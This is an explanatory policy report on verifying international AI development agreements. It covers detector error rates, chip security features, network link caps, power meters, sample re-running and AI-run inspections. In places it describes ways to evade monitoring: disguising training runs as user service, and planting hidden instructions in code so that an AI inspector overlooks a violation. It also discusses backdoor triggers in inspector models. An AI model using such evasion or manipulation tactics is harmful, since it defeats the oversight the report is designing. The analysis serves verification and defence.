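Trials of a detector need many cases. If it raises no false alarms at 300 innocent sites, testers can be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1 percent. Showing a rate below 0.3 percent would take about 1,000 sites, and the world may not have that many data centers drawing more than 10 megawatts. If the detector catches all 20 disguised training runs in a trial, testers can be 95 percent confident only that it catches at least 86 percent of runs disguised in the ways they tried.

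A monitoring system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the findings it calls 80 percent likely turn out to be true. An experimental Air Force system was badly calibrated, reporting 90 percent confidence while being right 25 percent of the time. An agency can measure calibration on questions whose answers soon become known, such as when a data center will open, but it may never learn whether it was right about a rival's unreleased model.

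In independent replication, a second team repeats the work with its own data and software, which can expose mistakes peculiar to the first team.

Secret monitoring systems are rarely tested in public or by outsiders, because publishing their detection limits would show rivals how much they can hide, and few outsiders have the clearance to check the work. Daley suggests that tests should use threat models agreed in advance, disclose their funding, be independently replicated and report confidence intervals. For sensitive systems, a panel that both sides trusted could keep the methods secret and release only its conclusions and their range of uncertainty.

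Rivals have tested monitoring technology together before. The Group of Scientific Experts began work long before governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the treaty's verification system. AI is changing too fast for such a long project, so Daley proposes short testing cycles, which could start as parallel national exercises.

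Even with good tests, governments must decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from seismologists. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required inspections. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley warns that opponents of an AI agreement could likewise cite every conceivable evasion as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

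### Confirming a finding

With the error rates used earlier, the chance that a flagged site is covert rises from 7 to 59 percent if a second independent sensor also flags it. A third would raise it to about 96 percent. Because these gains depend on the sensors being independent, chip-sales records or a source on the staff would confirm an alarm from a satellite image better than a second image would.

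Human review adds independent evidence only if the reviewers don't start from the software's answer. An agency could show them the raw images without a score, mix in sites that raised no alarm, and ask for the best innocent explanation of each. It could also include old cases with known answers to test whether reviewers still catch mistakes.

A state that has confirmed a finding may then need to convince its allies or the rival itself. Quoting an intercepted message would reveal which communication channel the state can read, but withholding the evidence would leave others with only its word. For example, an American official told reporters that DeepSeek had trained a model on banned chips but would not say how the US government knew.

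A state can sometimes replace a secret source with one it can safely reveal. Once a spy has identified a building, for example, the government can buy a commercial photograph of it and ask the rival to explain an extra substation visible there. The government can also tell inspectors where to look. In 1993 the United States showed the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The agency's own samples had already contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium production, so the case did not depend on trusting the United States. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

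Evidence that a state shares with others may still be unreliable. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claim came largely from an Iraqi informant in Germany who had made it up, and the council had no way to question him.

Baker and colleagues set out increasingly forceful responses to findings that stay ambiguous. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a standing commission like those that arms-control treaties have used. It could then investigate the suspect site more closely, demand more intrusive access, ask the owner to switch off some chips in the meantime, or impose a partial penalty. Starting with the mildest steps matters because most alarms are likely to be false.

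### Checking a rival's declaration

Baker and colleagues propose that each country confidentially declare its large AI computing sites and what it used them for. A verifier would have to confirm that the declared work took place as described and followed the agreed rules, that the declared sites did no other large-scale work, and that there were no hidden sites. A country that wants to cheat needs to defeat only the weakest of these checks. If the verifier would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 40 percent of hidden sites, the country will build a hidden site.

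Some agreements need fewer checks. To enforce a limit on how many chips a country may own, a verifier would only have to look for undeclared chips, not monitor how the declared ones were used.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. Each layer could in principle support all four checks.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Access needed | Readiness | Main weakness |
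|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code, data and models the chips ran | Secure chips, plus inspections for tampering | Limited versions exist; robust ones need major work | States could probably break current versions |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | Devices on data-center cables that both sides have vetted | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Encrypted or untapped traffic |
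| Power meters and other physical sensors | Activity that does not fit the declared work | Sensors near the chips, plus trusted computers to re-run samples | Needs research and installation | Small violations disappear in measurement error |
| Whistleblower programs | Anything that staff know | Regular private contact with staff | Soon | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Permission to question staff | Soon | People may lie well |
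| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | No cooperation | In use now | Hard for others to check, and adversarial |

Security features in the chips would give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but would rely on the suspect chips to report on their own work. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies. Replacing insecure chips would be very expensive, at $120 billion for four million H100s priced at $30,000 each. Separate taps and meters avoid part of this problem because engineers can design them for security alone and fit them to existing chips, but they provide only indirect evidence of what a chip is doing.

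Verification methods that rely on people need little new technology and can expose attempts to defeat monitoring devices. Large AI projects have involved many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini named 1,254. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation. AI progress could therefore weaken the verification methods that are easiest to introduce.

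*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), gives rough estimates of how long individual mechanisms would take to develop. The table lists the main ones.

| Mechanism | What it establishes | Access needed | Time to develop, as estimated in 2024 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Declared chips are where they should be | Inspectors and cameras | Under 1 year | States may refuse entry |
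| Timing signals to chips | A chip's rough location | Online chips with a secret key | 2–4 years | Anyone who extracts the key can fake the location |
| Capping links between groups of chips | The groups are not training one large model together | Network equipment and cameras, but no code | Under 1 year | Training methods that need less communication |
| Power signatures | Chips are still doing an approved task | A temporary look at the code, then meters | Under 2 years | The site may show false code |
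| Re-running samples | The declared computation took place | Full records, in a data center both sides trust | 1–5 years | The records contain the owner's most valuable secrets |
| Secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is doing, with the option of blocking it | New devices in tamper-proof cases | 2–5 years | Hidden flaws in the device |
| Matching fingerprints of models | The model that testers examined is the one in use | Secure computing on AI chips | 1–4 years | Current chips may not withstand a state's attack |
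| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Safe contact with staff | Under 1 year | Small, closely watched teams |

Timing a chip's reply to a server limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the server's request, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers from the server.

The estimates cover development time but not the time needed to reach an agreement. On-site inspection is the most mature option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously. Scher and Thiergart argue more broadly that access can substitute for technology, so countries that admitted inspectors could verify a good deal before the more discreet devices were ready.

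### How a site can show that it is serving users

Suppose a company says that its chips are answering customers' questions and not training a large model. It could prove part of this claim by limiting the connections between the chips. Answering questions requires a group of dozens to a few hundred closely linked chips, and little data except text leaves the group. In a large training run, thousands of chips must keep exchanging corrections to the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

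For illustration, a group that produces 250,000 words or word fragments a second, at four bytes each, sends out one megabyte a second. The site could cap each group at ten megabytes a second. Training a model with a trillion adjustable values might require each group to send two terabytes of corrections at every step, which would take more than two days under that cap. A run of 50,000 steps would take over 300 years.

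The cap becomes less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites experiments that cut communication about 500-fold with little loss of performance. With that reduction, the same run would take less than eight months. The experiments used small models and only four servers, so nobody knows whether the reduction would hold for a frontier model. But a verifier would have to keep tightening the cap as the methods improved, and a tight cap may interfere with legitimate services that handle images or video.

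Inspectors could also use power meters. They would examine the code while the site served users, record the pattern of power use, and afterwards monitor only the meter. Scher and Thiergart think that without that first inspection, a state could disguise training as serving users, perhaps by making the training 20 percent slower. Kimpson and colleagues are more optimistic because only one disguise defeated their detector, which was to vary how much real work the chips did in each step.

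A verifier could also re-run a random sample of the answers that the site says it gave. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how to do this so exactly that even the rounding errors match. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so a match also confirms which hardware and software produced the answer. If a fraction p of the site's records is false, the chance that a sample of k records includes at least one false record is:

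1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1 percent of a site's records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, whether the site answered a million questions or a trillion. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could run the checks. But the verifier needs the exact model, so the owner would insist on running the checks on a computer that can't leak it.

A perfect match shows that the declared answers are real, but the site might also have done other work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would capture all traffic in and out of a data center. It would store a short code calculated from each piece of data, which would make it hard for the owner to alter the records later. Because reinforcement learning can look much like serving customers, such a record could help show that answers went to customers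 and did not stay inside to train another model.

The last step is to add up the computing. Under the earlier assumptions, a site with 100,000 H100s can do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training in 90 days. If the verifier has confirmed that 85 percent of the chips' time went to serving users, the remaining time allows almost 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, a hidden run could pass 10^26 FLOP in about six and a half months. Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory, so a job declared at 10^25 FLOP may use 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest owner could claim to be repeating calculations and use the extra computing for something else.

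Cloud companies could do some of this checking with records they mostly keep already. Seferis and Fist examine customers who hide a training run by splitting it into successive pieces, spreading it over several accounts, or disguising it as other work. They argue that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that these providers could uncover most such schemes, or delay them until the resulting model was out of date, by pooling data on chips, network traffic and customers' identities. This is a plausible way to police companies, but it is much weaker between rival states because a government could order its cloud companies to falsify the records. Baker and colleagues assume that chip designers, manufacturers and cloud providers may all be helping the state to cheat.

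### Why access is hard to grant

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. In Daley's summary, access that shows whether a rival is complying may also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war, and the problem is worst where permitted and prohibited work share a building.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two properties of a technology that make the trade-off better or worse. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. A missile silo is easy to identify as military and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain many trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in the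 collection by Kreps and colleagues, because its civilian and military uses often look identical and are intertwined.

A rival might want to verify that nobody is training a model above 10^26 FLOP in a data center with 100,000 H100s, of which 80,000 run a public chatbot and 20,000 serve the armed forces. Looking at the chips would not help, because they are the same for both uses. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles faced a similar problem with two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, though the treaty banned only one. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces that inspectors could use to tell them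 apart.

Because the two uses are integrated, checking the logs would show more than whether the site was complying. A sudden rise in military use might reveal a coming operation, and records of breakdowns might show how well the armed forces could work in a crisis. The owner might therefore ask to exempt the military chips. But 20,000 H100s could pass 10^26 FLOP in about five months, so the exemption would allow the training run that the rival fears.

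Limiting the links between groups of military chips would be a better compromise. The rival could confirm that the chips were not training a large model together, without learning which questions officers asked. The owner could also move the military chips to a separate building. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers apart from sensitive military sites. Separation would make inspections of the commercial chips less risky, but it would also make it easier for an attacker to identify and target the military building.

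Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" whose rules would make military systems recognizable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to markets. Such rules could make military projects that follow them easier to identify, but they would do little to expose a secret project, since its owner could leave off the watermark.

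Even yes-or-no reports can reveal secrets over time. Daley points out that a series of them may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if AI combines them with satellite images and hiring records. He therefore wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that inspectors receive the evidence of compliance separately from everything else, and the inspected state can check what the inspectors kept. Without this, better AI analysis could make agreement harder, because the inspected state would share less if its rival could infer more, and the rival would then demand more access.

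### Letting an AI do the inspecting

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could ease this problem by reading the code and commands at a data center and reporting only whether the site was complying. The owner could erase the AI's memory after each visit, so it wouldn't retain trade secrets as a human inspector would. The AI could also follow up on something suspicious, which a fixed test can't do. Sealed testing has a modest precedent. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has used secure computing features in a pilot project to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

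Both governments would approve one version of the inspector and put it on a computer that neither could alter alone. The owner would supply the code, logs and model files. A guarded connection would let out only a single "yes" or "no", because even a few kilobytes might be enough to leak a valuable algorithm.

Programmers already use AI to review code, so capability is becoming less of an obstacle to AI inspection, but establishing that the inspection can be trusted is harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the verifier must ensure that the right review happens every time, and that the AI is skilled, resists manipulation and does not sabotage the inspection. The inspected side has a strong incentive to look for weaknesses. It might hide instructions in its code that cause the AI to ignore a violation, or show the AI a harmless program while the chips run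 a different one.

China would also suspect an American-built AI inspector of having a secret instruction to clear American sites, and the United States would suspect the same of a Chinese one. Publishing the model's weights would let both sides study it, but no known method can prove that a large model contains no hidden trigger. The two governments could learn more from blind trials in which each side planted violations for the inspector to find, although these trials might never expose a trigger that only the model's builder knew about.

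The two governments could each supply an inspector and require a site to satisfy both. Suppose each inspector misses 10 percent of violations and wrongly fails 5 percent of innocent sites, and their errors are independent. Only 1 percent of violations would pass both, but almost 10 percent of innocent sites would fail at least one. If the two governments had trained their inspectors on similar data, more violations would pass both.

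A wrong verdict of "compliant" could do great harm, because the rival might relax its other monitoring while a dangerous project continued. A wrong verdict of "violation" is hard to disprove, because the report gives no reasons and the owner may have to reveal the code to show that the verdict is wrong. A rival with a policy of sabotage might attack the site before the owner could do so. Governments would do better to treat a failed inspection as grounds for questions and a second inspection rather than as proof of cheating.

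### Inspectors inside AI companies

Some American AI companies have begun to admit outside assessors. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that Anthropic had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. An older example, backed by law, is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's program of resident inspectors, which has covered every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

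These arrangements show that outsiders can work inside a frontier developer without halting its research. They are a weak guide to inspections between rivals, because the companies chose to admit the assessors, and no assessor works for a hostile government. Redactions would also matter more, since Beijing would be unlikely to accept cuts like those Anthropic made to METR's study of its research speed. Rivals might accept a neutral agency more readily, but Baker and colleagues caution that one could take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. They suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

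Britain wants to begin with broader principles. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. Independent checks starting that year would have to rely mainly on inspectors, staff interviews and limits on network links, because most devices that could do the checks while revealing less information are still in development.
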